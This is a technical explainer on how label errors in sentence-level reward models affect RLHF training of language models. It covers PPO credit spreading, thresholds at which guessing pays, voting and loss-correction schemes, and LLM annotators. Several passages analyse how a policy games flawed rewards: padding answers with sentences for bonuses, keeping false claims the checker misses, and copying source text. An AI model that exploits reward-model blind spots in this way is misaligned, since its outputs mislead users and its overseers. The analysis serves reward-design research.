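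The Apollo sentence "It landed on the Moon on 20 July, five days later." has two sub-sentences, both relevant, so the comma receives +0.3. The full stop receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the factual error, for a total of −0.2. If the factual reward model misses the error, the full stop receives +0.8 instead. A wrong verdict always changes the reward by twice the weight, or 1.0 in this case.

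### How a wrong reward spreads to other words

Wu and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which doesn't use these rewards directly. A second network, the value model, predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. PPO compares this prediction with what happens next:

surprise at t = reward at t + predicted reward after t − predicted reward before t

The credit for a token, called its advantage, adds up this surprise and all later ones, with less weight for those further away:

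advantage of t = surprise at t + λ × surprise at t+1 + λ² × surprise at t+2 + …

The full formula has another discount factor, γ, set to 1 here for simplicity. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model.

Wu and colleagues use λ = 0.95. If the reward for a sentence is too high by 1.0, the credit for its last token is also too high by 1.0, and the error gets smaller for earlier tokens.

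| Distance before the end of the sentence | Error in the token's credit |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 1.00 |
| 10 tokens | 0.60 |
| 20 tokens | 0.36 |
| 50 tokens | 0.08 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 |

In a 20-token sentence with plenty of text before it, 64% of the misplaced credit stays within the sentence and 36% goes to earlier ones. If the reward model misses the "five days" error, the policy also gets some undeserved credit for the lift-off date in the first sentence. Words after the sentence containing the error are not directly affected.

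The decay also means that a correct reward may not fall on the right words. In "Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins then walked on the surface", the penalty is strongest on the last words, although the mistake is the name "Michael Collins".

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, add up all later sentence rewards without decay. A wrong reward for the tenth sentence therefore changes the credit for the first sentence as much as for the tenth.

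The value model can spread errors further because it learns from the rewards that follow each position. With no discounting (γ = 1), distant rewards count as much as near ones, so one wrong reward at the end of an answer changes the training target for every position before it. But an isolated mistake has little lasting effect because the value model averages over many answers.

If, however, the reward model always scores the claim that Collins walked on the Moon as correct, the value model learns to predict a high reward as soon as the policy has written "Neil Armstrong and Michael". Those words then receive credit before the sentence ends. The same may happen in answers to similar questions.

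Wrong predictions also affect later tokens. If the value model's prediction is too high by 1 at one position, the next token loses 1 point of credit, however good it is. Each token before that position gains at most 0.05.

### When an extra sentence pays off

Suppose the factual reward model misses a share M of bad sentences and wrongly flags a share F of good ones. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a weight w, the average rewards are

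good sentence: w × (1 − 2F)

bad sentence: −w × (1 − 2M)

The gap between them is 2w × (1 − M − F), so the mistakes shrink it by the factor 1 − M − F. If a sentence has a probability p of being true, its expected reward is positive when

p > (1 − 2M) / (2 × (1 − M − F))

| Missed (M) | Wrongly flagged (F) | Good sentence | Bad sentence | Gap, compared with perfect rewards | An extra sentence pays off if p exceeds |
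|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +1.0w | −1.0w | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | +0.6w | −0.6w | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | +0.8w | −0.4w | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 30% | +0.4w | −0.8w | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | +0.8w | 0 | 40% | 0% |

With M = 30% and F = 10%, the policy gains from adding any sentence that is more than one-third likely to be true. With perfect rewards, the threshold would be one-half. Missed errors reward guessing, while false flags make the policy too cautious. When the two rates are equal, the threshold stays at one-half, but the gap in average reward between true and false sentences shrinks.

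The published accuracy and F1 score of Wu and colleagues' factual model allow a rough estimate of how often it misjudges sentences. If errors were as common in the test sentences as in the training data, the model missed about 28% of bad sentences and wrongly flagged about 20% of good ones, which would put the threshold at 42%. For the relevance model, both rates come to about 30%, so its threshold would be close to one-half, but the gap would be only 39% of what perfect rewards would give.

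This calculation assumes that the reward model makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of sentence and that an extra sentence doesn't change the rewards for later ones. It also assumes that the policy can leave the sentence out. If the policy has to write something, only the difference between the rewards for true and false sentences matters, and the reward for a true sentence is still higher.

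The other rewards can matter more than the threshold. A relevant sentence with no commas earns an extra 0.3 whether or not it is true. With perfect factual rewards, this lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. With M = 30% and F = 10%, even a sentence that is certainly false earns 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 on average. The "five days" sentence has two relevant parts, so it earns +0.1 in total even when the reward models make no mistakes. A correct version would earn +1.1, but guessing the number of days still earns the policy more than leaving the sentence out.

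A policy rewarded only for factual accuracy in long-answer tasks may write very short answers, so the reward in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also includes terms for detail and relevance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding accuracy and detail is still not enough, since a policy can score well on both with true statements that don't answer the question.

The penalty for drifting limits how far these incentives can move the policy, but it also makes the size of the reward gap matter more. In theory, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(difference in reward / β). If the starting model is equally likely to write a true or a false version of a sentence, perfect factual rewards give a difference of 1.0 and odds of 28 to 1, so about 3% of the sentences are false. With M = 30% and F = 10%, the difference is 0.6, the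 odds are 7.4 to 1, and 12% are false. Real training may stop before it reaches this balance.

### Sentence rewards compared with one score per answer

In their preference training, Wu and colleagues gave each answer one score and used λ = 0.99, so an error in the score of a 100-token answer still reaches the first token at 37% of its strength. Sentence rewards give the algorithm more information about where the mistakes are, but each reward can itself be wrong.

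Whether sentence rewards or whole-answer scores have less random variation depends on how they are used. Suppose an answer has n sentences, each worth +1 if good and −1 if bad, and the whole-answer score measures their sum. Let τ² be the error variance of the whole-answer score, and σ² the error variance of a sentence reward after it is divided by 1 − M − F. This division makes the comparison fair by restoring the full gap between the average rewards of good and bad sentences.

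For ranking whole answers of equal length, the errors of all the sentences add up. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer, sentence rewards have the lower variance only when

n × σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) < τ²

For judging a single sentence, the other sentences are a source of noise in the whole-answer score. If v is the variance in the true worth of sentences, the sentence reward has the lower variance when

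σ² < τ² + (n − 1) × v

For ten sentences, 90% of them true, with M = 30% and F = 10%, σ² is 1.13 and v is 0.36. Even an error-free whole-answer score has a variance of 9 × 0.36 = 3.24 when used to judge one sentence, nearly three times that of the sentence reward. Under PPO, later sentences add a little noise to the sentence's credit, but with 20-token sentences and λ = 0.95 the total variance is only about 1.35.

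For ranking whole answers by the sum of their sentence scores, however, the errors on ten sentences have a combined standard deviation of 3.4 if they are independent. Changing one sentence from bad to good raises the sum by 2, so this error is equivalent to 1.7 sentences. A person or model that scores whole answers directly will rank them more reliably if the typical error is smaller than that. If the sentence errors have a correlation of 0.2, the limit rises to 2.8 sentences.

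The advantage of scoring single sentences also shrinks as the policy improves. If 99% of sentences are true, the other nine sentences add only 0.36 to the variance of a whole-answer score, while the sentence reward still has an error variance of 1.01. The whole-answer score could then be the better reward, but only if its typical error were less than half a sentence.

Some errors don't cancel out, however many answers the policy writes. With M = 30%, F = 10% and a weight w of 0.5, every sentence, true or false, earns an average bonus of w × (M − F) = 0.1. Ten extra sentences bring a bonus of 1.0, more than the 0.6 that the policy gains by correcting one false sentence. Whole-answer scores can also favour length, but their formula doesn't add the same error once per sentence.

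### Random mistakes and blind spots

Each update combines many answers, so random mistakes on similar sentences largely cancel out, leaving a smaller gap between the rewards for good and bad sentences. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion for whole-answer rewards in *Rate or Fate?*. They analyse GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer gets credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

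In their model, the share of bad answers changes at a speed proportional to J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate), the same factor as 1 − M − F. If J is above zero, bad answers gradually disappear, and noise mainly slows this. If J is below zero, bad answers take over. Training a small model to write Python programs produced the predicted reversal near J = 0. Their basic equations leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they don't contradict the calculation above, in which noise also changes the end result.

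However, an average error rate can hide a type of error that the reward model usually misses. Suppose 80% of the policy's false sentences are ordinary mistakes and 20% resemble the claim about Collins. If the reward model misses 15% of the ordinary mistakes and 90% of the Collins-type errors, its overall miss rate is 30%. If F is 10%, true sentences and Collins-type errors both receive +0.8w on average, so the reward doesn't favor true sentences over these errors. If the reward model missed 95% of the Collins-type errors, they would receive a higher average reward than true sentences.

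Training then removes the ordinary mistakes and leaves the Collins-type ones. If three-quarters of the ordinary mistakes disappear and all the Collins-type ones remain, the miss rate on the new answers rises from 30% to 52.5%, although the reward model hasn't changed. An accuracy test on the old answers would not reveal this increase.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) tested several patterns of error on short programming tasks. Each program's reward was the share of three tests that it passed, so the test results are comparable to labels on parts of an answer, although they are combined into one reward. The researchers reversed test results with a 10% probability, and replaced the real tests with two language models that guessed the results. The scores below are the best that an 8-billion-parameter policy reached on correctly marked validation problems.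 The policy scored 0.487 before training.

| Source of error | Training runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.900 |
| One test reversed for all programs in a group | 2 | 0.893 |
| All results for a whole group reversed | 6 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single program reversed | 2 | 0.864 |
| Single results reversed independently | 2 | 0.854 |
| Judgements by a 30-billion-parameter model | 1 | 0.871 |
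| Judgements by a 4-billion-parameter model | 1 | 0.704 |

Reversing the rewards of a whole group swaps good and bad for every program in it. At a rate of 10%, nine groups move the policy in the right direction for each one that moves it in the wrong direction, so on average 80% of the correct signal remains. Independent reversals change which program in the group looks best, and they did more damage in these runs. They also most closely match unrelated mistakes on single sentences.

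The low score with the smaller judge fits the idea that a model's systematic errors are worse than random ones. But the two judges differed in the number and type of their errors, and the researchers trained only one policy with each. They also drew new random errors each time a problem was repeated, so the four artificial patterns don't show the effect of errors that persist throughout training.

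The direction of systematic errors depends on who or what does the checking. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rigid rule-based checkers reject correct ones. Going by the break-even table, accepting wrong solutions would push the policy towards guessing, and rejecting correct ones would push it towards caution.

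Not all reward errors harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simplified policy, that errors on outputs the policy hardly ever produces have a negligible effect. It also shows that giving a mediocre output too low a reward can help, because the policy might otherwise settle on that output instead of finding a better one. For the same reason, rewarding partly correct answers can slow training when the policy produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

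That last result is a possible objection to sentence rewards, which give an answer credit for three good sentences even if the fourth gives the wrong conclusion. But the theory assumes rewards for complete outputs, a single prompt and exactly calculated updates, so it is uncertain how far it applies to sentence rewards.

### Results with human sentence labels

Wu and colleagues compared their policy with one trained on whole-answer preferences, using 200 test questions. Annotators judged the answers from sentence-level training better overall on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on 90 (45%). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −4 to +16, so it could easily be due to chance.

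The result for completeness is stronger. The policy's answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference of 10 points with an interval of about 3 to 17. The annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the policy's answers. Preference training had also reduced factual errors, but it had increased irrelevant text relative to the starting model.

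These judgements can't rule out that the policy learned to make false claims that the workers don't notice, because the same group labelled the training data and may have accepted the same false claims both times.

Wu and colleagues trained the policy with three different weights for relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. Small changes in the rewards strongly affected the policy.

| Relevance weight | Length (0.3 = 100) | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score |
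|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

A lower weight made the answers longer, more complete and, according to the reward model, more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the policy copying more from the source passages, which are accurate but not always relevant. The last three columns are scores from the reward models used in training, so they show what the policy learned to score well on, which may differ from human judgments.

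These results also suggest that noisier relevance labels could lead to longer answers, even if the factual labels stayed the same. If the reward model's mistakes reduce the relevance gap by a third, a relevant sub-sentence loses as much of its advantage over an irrelevant one as it would if the relevance weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2. This comparison is only approximate when misses and false flags are not equally common.

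In the extreme case, 1 − M − F is zero and the reward model can't distinguish good from bad. In the closest experiment, Wu and colleagues removed each reward model in turn. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factual model, answers became 23% shorter and contained many invented facts. For example, the policy trained this way put the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia at about $2 billion, which was the cost of the whole disaster.

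Sentence rewards showed their clearest advantage in a separate experiment on toxic language. The most toxic of four texts had an average toxicity of 0.192 for the original GPT-2 model, 0.130 after training with one score per text, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also made the text more fluent.

The sentence scores came from Perspective, an automatic classifier trained on human toxicity ratings, rather than from annotators. Perspective also measured the final result. The reward for each sentence was how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. If Perspective overestimates the toxicity after the second sentence, the second reward is too low and the third is too high by the same amount. These errors cancel in the total, while wrong labels on separate facts add up. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of rewarding each sentence for its own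 effect, but not how well the method works with noisy human labels. The texts were also very short, at most 48 tokens.

### Later experiments with automatic labels

More recently, researchers have mostly used software to judge single sentences or facts. FSPO, the method in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), splits a model's reasoning into sentences. A language model then scores each sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise.

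Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *FARCA* that a sentence may contain both true and false claims, so a single reward for the whole sentence gives some words the wrong credit. Their method finds the words that express each claim and credits them separately, giving less weight to automatic verdicts that seem unreliable. In 10.7% of cases, this reversed the direction of the credit the words would have received from the answer's overall reward.

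The table shows average scores on four tests of factual accuracy, calculated from their results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewards only for format and the final answer | 23.2 |
| FSPO, one verdict per sentence | 20.0 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |
| FARCA, but with credit averaged over each sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA, but with every verdict treated as reliable | 24.4 |

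FSPO did worse than training with no factual rewards, which fits the theory that misplaced credit does harm. But Xie and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and FSPO also scored 17 points lower on a mathematics test, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. FARCA gained 10 points on the same test, although the mathematics problems had no factual rewards. The last two rows are better evidence because each changes only one part of the method. They suggest that precise placement and reliability weights each add about one point, a difference small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

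Sentence scores can also be used without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rate each sentence on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and used the ratings to decide how strongly to train on each sentence. A wrong rating therefore mainly affects training on its own sentence, since there is no value model to spread the error.

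The selected sentences may also have a higher proportion of rating errors than the full set. When one answer is longer, the method uses only the highest-rated sentences from the preferred answer or the lowest-rated ones from the other, and some of those will have extreme ratings because GPT-4o made a mistake.

On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a 7-billion-parameter model won 29.4% of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 29.8% with sentence ratings for helpfulness alone, and 30.3% with all five qualities. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these results are practically the same. A model with no earlier preference training gained more, rising from 3.7% to 6.9%. A GPT-4 model picked the winners, and it may have some of the same biases and miss some of the same errors as the GPT-4 model that rated the sentences.

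## Ways to reduce the noise and what they cost

A developer can get cleaner labels by paying for more of them, paying for more careful ones, or correcting for the mistakes during training. Some newer methods use no human segment labels. In most of the examples below, annotators miss 20% of bad sentences and wrongly flag 3% of good ones, which is one of the pairs of error rates that roughly fit A and B's table.

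### Votes and expert decisions

Suppose three such annotators label every sentence and make independent mistakes. A majority vote misses a bad sentence when at least two of them miss it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The same calculation gives a false-flag rate of 0.3%. If one flag is enough to mark a sentence as bad, the three annotators miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of bad sentences, but they wrongly flag 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% of good ones.

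The table applies these rules to 1,000 sentences, 100 of them bad. The label counts assume that the developer stops asking for labels on a sentence once the result is certain and that the expert is always right.

| Rule | Labels | Expert checks | Errors missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 27 |
| All three must flag | 1,172 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 2,084 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
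| One flag out of three is enough | 2,744 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| One annotator, expert checks every flag | 1,000 | 107 | 20 | 0 |
| Two annotators, expert settles the splits | 2,000 | 84 | 4 | 1 |
| One flag out of three, expert checks every flag | 2,744 | 178 | 1 | 0 |

A majority vote takes much less work than three full sets of labels, because the third annotator only reads the 84 sentences on which the first two differ. It suits published error rates and training data, where missed errors and false flags both matter. Requiring three flags takes little work and gives almost no false flags, but it misses half of the errors. The sentences it flags can serve as clear examples for teaching new annotators. Accepting a single flag makes sense when a miss could be dangerous, as with drug doses, or when an expert will check the flags. Without that check, 44% of the flags would be false.

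Real adjudicators make mistakes and may defer to the label they see first, so the expert rows may be worse value than they look. Adjudicating splits also leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, because the expert never sees a bad sentence that nobody flagged. Suppose that half of the errors each annotator misses are like the claim about Michael Collins, which nobody catches. A majority of three then misses 13% of bad sentences instead of 10%, and the rule that accepts a single flag misses 10% instead of 0.8%.

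### Repeat labels or new sentences

A project with a budget of 12,000 annotations, the figure used in *Clean or Annotate* (2021), can label 12,000 examples once, or label 4,000 examples three times and take the majority label. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once is better when examples are cheap, annotations are expensive and annotator quality is above a threshold. The first two conditions usually hold for model-written text, since a model can produce new sentences for almost nothing.

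Whether single labels or a majority vote of three gives a more precise estimate also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose a developer knows the annotators' error rates and wants to estimate how often a certain kind of sentence is bad. If 10% of these sentences are bad, 12,000 labels on separate sentences give as precise an estimate as about 23,000 labels with three per sentence. If only 1% are bad, voting is better, and 12,000 labels with three per sentence give as precise an estimate as about 17,000 single labels. When errors are that rare, most of a single annotator's flags are false, and a vote removes nearly all of these false flags. For the same number of labels, the two methods are equally precise when about 2% of sentences are bad, or about 4% if the third annotator labels only the sentences on which the first two disagree.

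Repeat labels also reduce a reward model's bias against flagging sentences. A model trained on single labels from these annotators flags a sentence only if it is more than 61% likely to be bad, and training on more sentences doesn't change that threshold. Training on each sentence's majority label lowers it to 56%.

A project can divide its budget between labeling new examples and relabeling the same ones. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes giving some examples one label and others many. The repeat labels can also be used to estimate error rates. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of objects marked in images such as chest X-rays, repeat labels were worth their cost under a limited budget only with training methods designed for several annotators.

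### Labelling only some of the sentences

Annotators can also save time by labelling a random sample of each answer. Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on half of a summary's clauses correlated with scores based on all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89. Each annotator received a different random half, which worked better than giving everyone the same clauses. When annotators labelled 30% of the clauses or fewer, scores for the biomedical articles varied more between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did.

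Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three sentences of a medical answer had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores from six. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the three sentences are part of the six, so even random labels would give a correlation of about √(3/6) = 0.71. The summary results, which use Kendall's tau, are much further above chance because the equivalent baseline is 0.5.

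The physicians needed 460 seconds to score six sentences and 239 seconds to score a whole answer. At $25 an hour, each physician cost $3.19 per answer for sentence scoring and $1.66 for whole-answer scoring. Bologna and colleagues say that scoring three sentences takes about as long as rating the whole answer. Scoring fewer sentences may save less time on long texts, because annotators must read the source however many clauses they label. In a test by Krishna and colleagues, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds across all clauses.

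Partial labelling suits evaluation because a random half of the sentences gives the right error rate on average, and the extra variation mostly cancels out over hundreds of answers. In training, the reward model learns from each labelled sentence, so half as many labels provide roughly half as much information. The developer must also leave the unlabelled sentences out of the loss, because treating them as "no error" would raise the miss rate from 20% to 60%.

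Sampling can still help training if annotators use the time saved to label more answers. In the earlier example, where mistakes within an answer had a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 labels were worth about 360 independent ones at ten sentences per answer, and would be worth about 560 at five. But if one sentence in a six-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial labelling may work poorly when summaries have very few errors, though this wasn't a problem with the systems they studied.

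Asking annotators for less detail about each error also saves time. When Kocmi and colleagues dropped error types from their translation protocol, the median time per passage fell from 38 to 29 seconds, or from 49 to 34 when they averaged the annotators' medians. They also paid the specialists who assigned error types twice the hourly wage, so a label with error types cost two and a half to three times as much. But annotators highlighted fewer of the planted errors under the simpler protocol, so training data collected with it will contain more missed errors.

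### Training, instructions and screening

Researchers widely recommend practice rounds and detailed instructions, but they rarely measure the effect. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries. Only 9 described the instructions or the interface, and only 12 reported agreement between annotators. Bologna and colleagues reviewed 14 medical studies with expert annotators, of which 4 reported agreement.

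The available before-and-after figures show modest gains. For example, agreement rose slightly when translators revised existing error marks. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots in which physicians had to explain large disagreements, and gave them a codebook (a guide with definitions and examples) to consult throughout. They report no agreement figures from before these steps, so the effect of the steps is unknown. Even with the codebook, the physicians agreed poorly about risk warnings.

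Krishna and colleagues tested one popular aid, which highlights source passages that seem relevant to a clause. Annotators checked 100 clauses, half of which contained a planted error.

| Highlights in the source | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds |

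Even highlights the researchers picked by hand didn't improve accuracy or agreement. They did help annotators judge the first few clauses faster, before the annotators knew the source well.

Choosing skilled annotators may matter more than giving annotators help. In the trial described earlier, experienced writers were far more accurate than crowdworkers. Planting errors in the text is also a cheap way to keep checking annotators during a project, and the share they leave unmarked is an estimate of how often they miss real errors. That estimate is probably too low if the planted errors are as obvious as the random words that Kocmi and colleagues used.

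### Corrections during reward-model training

**Soft labels** keep the information in a split vote. If A flags a sentence and B passes it, the label is 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. With s as the share of annotators who flagged the sentence, the loss becomes

loss = −s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

The loss for a vote share is the average of the losses for A's label and B's label, so in the long run the model still learns how often annotators flag such sentences. Vote shares preserve the annotators' uncertainty but don't correct misses or false flags.

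The probabilities from a Dawid–Skene model are better training targets if the model's assumptions hold. If 10% of sentences are bad, a sentence has a 99% chance of being bad when both annotators flagged it, 38% when only one did, and 0.5% when neither did. The chance is below 50% for a split vote because good sentences far outnumber bad ones, so most split votes come from one annotator flagging a good sentence by mistake.

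**Dropping or down-weighting contested sentences** is simpler. Removing the eight sentences that annotators disagreed on in the running example leaves 92 with few wrong labels. But about three of those eight are bad. That is nearly a third of all the bad sentences, and these three are likely to be hard cases, so the reward model would train mostly on easy ones. In the experiments on reasoning steps described earlier, this kind of filtering gave mixed results. Halving the weight of contested sentences is a compromise. Dropping them is easiest to justify when the guidelines allow either label, because then there is no single correct label to learn.

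**Loss correction** uses the error rates directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* traces the idea to Natarajan and colleagues (2013) and Patrini and colleagues (2017). One version replaces each label with

corrected label = (label − f) / (1 − m − f)

where m is the miss rate and f the false-flag rate. With m = 20% and f = 3%, a flag counts as 0.97/0.77 = 1.26 and a pass as −0.03/0.77 = −0.04. On average, a bad sentence then gets the right label:

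0.8 × 1.26 + 0.2 × (−0.04) = 1

A good sentence's corrected label averages 0.03 × 1.26 + 0.97 × (−0.04) ≈ 0. The loss has the same form, with the corrected label replacing s.

Annotator A flagged 10 of the 100 sentences, so A's corrected labels add up to 10 × 1.26 − 90 × 0.04, or about 9 bad sentences. But other error rates also fit A and B's table, and with those the same 10 flags could imply from about 6 to 17 bad sentences. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on how well m and f are estimated.

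Estimating the miss rate m accurately takes a lot of expert checking when errors are rare. Of 1,000 sentences, one annotator passes 893, and about 20 of these are bad. An expert who rechecks a random 200 of the 893 will find four or five bad ones on average, but could easily find one, which would put the miss rate at 5%, or nine, which would put it at 33%. The false-flag rate is easier to estimate because the expert only has to check the 107 flagged sentences.

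Correction also increases the variance of the labels. Dividing by 0.77 multiplies it by 1/0.77² = 1.69, so the developer needs about 69% more labels for the same precision. With m = 40% and f = 10%, the variance is four times as high. The corrected loss also has no lower limit. If the model gives a flagged sentence a 99.9% chance of being bad, the loss is −1.8, and it keeps falling as the score approaches 100%. This rewards the model for memorising labels, which is a serious risk when it sees the same data many times.

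A second version, called forward correction, adjusts the prediction instead of the label. The model estimates the chance p that a sentence is bad, and the loss compares the recorded label with the chance that an annotator would flag the sentence, which is f + (1 − m − f) × p. This loss can't fall below zero, but it still requires both m and f.

Neither version is necessary if every annotator has the same error rates on every kind of sentence and the developer only wants to classify sentences. In that case, lowering the cut-off for a flag, as described earlier, gives the same decisions. Correction is more useful when the developer knows that one annotator is stricter than another, because it can put their labels on the same scale.

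### Corrected rewards for the policy

Developers can apply the same arithmetic to the reward model's labels. Suppose the model misses 30% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and the reward is +1 for a sentence it passes and −1 for one it flags. The corrected rewards are +1.33 and −2. A true sentence then receives +1 on average and a false one −1, so adding a sentence raises the expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be true, up from 33% without the correction. The correction also multiplies the variance of the reward by 2.8.

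*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tests corrections of this kind on mathematics problems, with one reward per solution. Both of its methods did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards. The second was more stable when there was more noise, and it needs only an estimate of the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A small language model provides this estimate by rechecking a random sample of the rejected answers.

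The researchers also describe a problem with correcting rewards in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. This cancels any correction that shifts and rescales all the rewards equally, so such a correction only works if the developer applies it afterwards.

Their second method would need changes to work with sentence rewards. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, the method gives each accepted answer a weight of +0.1 and each rejected one −0.9. For whole answers, only the difference between the two weights matters, because every answer receives exactly one. But if each sentence received its own weight and the checker also missed 30% of false sentences, a true sentence would earn 0 on average and a false one −0.6. Adding a sentence would never raise the expected reward,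 so the policy would learn to write as little as possible.

### Sentence rewards from whole-answer preferences

Two methods from 2025 avoid human segment labels by training on people's choices between whole answers. The reward model gives each segment a score and combines the scores into a total for the answer. Training then lowers the usual preference loss:

loss = −log σ(total for the preferred answer − total for the other answer)

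Here σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Qiu and colleagues' reward model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and a sentence's reward is the change in that score. The sum of these changes is just the final score minus the starting score, so adding them up unweighted would make it an ordinary whole-answer model. The model therefore also learns a weight for each sentence.

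In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use shorter segments. They start a new segment wherever a language model is unusually uncertain about the next token, on the theory that words within a unit of meaning are easier to predict. The reward for the whole answer is the average of its segment rewards. During policy training, they adjust each segment's reward for its position in the answer, then divide it equally among the segment's tokens. They describe the results on three public tests as competitive with whole-answer and token-level rewards.

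Qiu and colleagues report that their reward model picked the better answer 2.7 points more often than a model that scores whole answers on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They then trained policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against its starting model, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
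|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer model | 56.0 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 58.7 |
| Token-level model | 55.1 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 63.8 |
| Whole-answer model, split into sentence rewards | 57.9 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 61.4 |
| Sentence model, one total per answer | 60.3 | 63.4 | 74.4 | 58.7 |
| Sentence model, sentence rewards | 60.3 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 63.0 |

The last two rows use the same reward model, so they show the effect of giving the rewards sentence by sentence. On AlpacaEval, this made no difference for the smaller policy and added 8 points for the larger one. On Arena-Hard, the token-level model did slightly better with the larger policy, but the benchmark has 500 questions, so each score is uncertain by about four points either way. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the winners in place of human judges.

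A more basic weakness is that preferences constrain only the total of the sentence scores. If people prefer an answer because of one excellent sentence, the reward model can fit that choice equally well by scoring every sentence slightly higher. It can identify the sentence responsible only from patterns across many answers. RewardBench also tests the total, so the 2.7-point gain does not show that the individual sentence scores are right.

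These methods also reproduce mistakes in the preferences. Annotators who don't notice that Collins never walked on the Moon may prefer the answer that says he did, and the model can then learn to reward that sentence. It is also unclear whether the preferences in this experiment were human. Qiu and colleagues say they were, but the paper that introduced the dataset, UltraFeedback, has "scaled AI feedback" in its title.

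### Language models as annotators

Language models can label every sentence at a much lower cost than human annotators, and they can process the same source repeatedly without fatigue. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with physicians on the correctness and relevance of medical answers about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Giving the model sentence-level instructions didn't consistently help.

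The evidence is less favourable for marking errors in translations. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. On the 2025 translations, span F1 was 0.30 or 0.31 between a model and a person, compared with 0.45 between two people. F1 based on overlapping characters was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.43 between two people. On the 2023 translations, three of the models came close to human agreement on major errors, with F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.43 against 0.45. On minor errors, all four models scored between 0.12 and 0.17, against 0.33 between two people.

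Results for overall scores varied by language and type of text. On the 2025 data, Gemini agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 8 of the 44 combinations, and significantly less in 20. The other three models did worse than people in 23 to 32 combinations. None of the four was among the strongest models available by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

At least 80% of the character positions the models gave for errors did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to find the errors by searching the text for the quoted words. A project that skipped this step would attach most of its flags to the wrong text.

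A vote among several models also won't help if they make the same mistake. Some translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators gave these the required zero, but the models consistently gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate. A reward model trained on the models' scores would reward the policy for translating into the wrong variety of Arabic.

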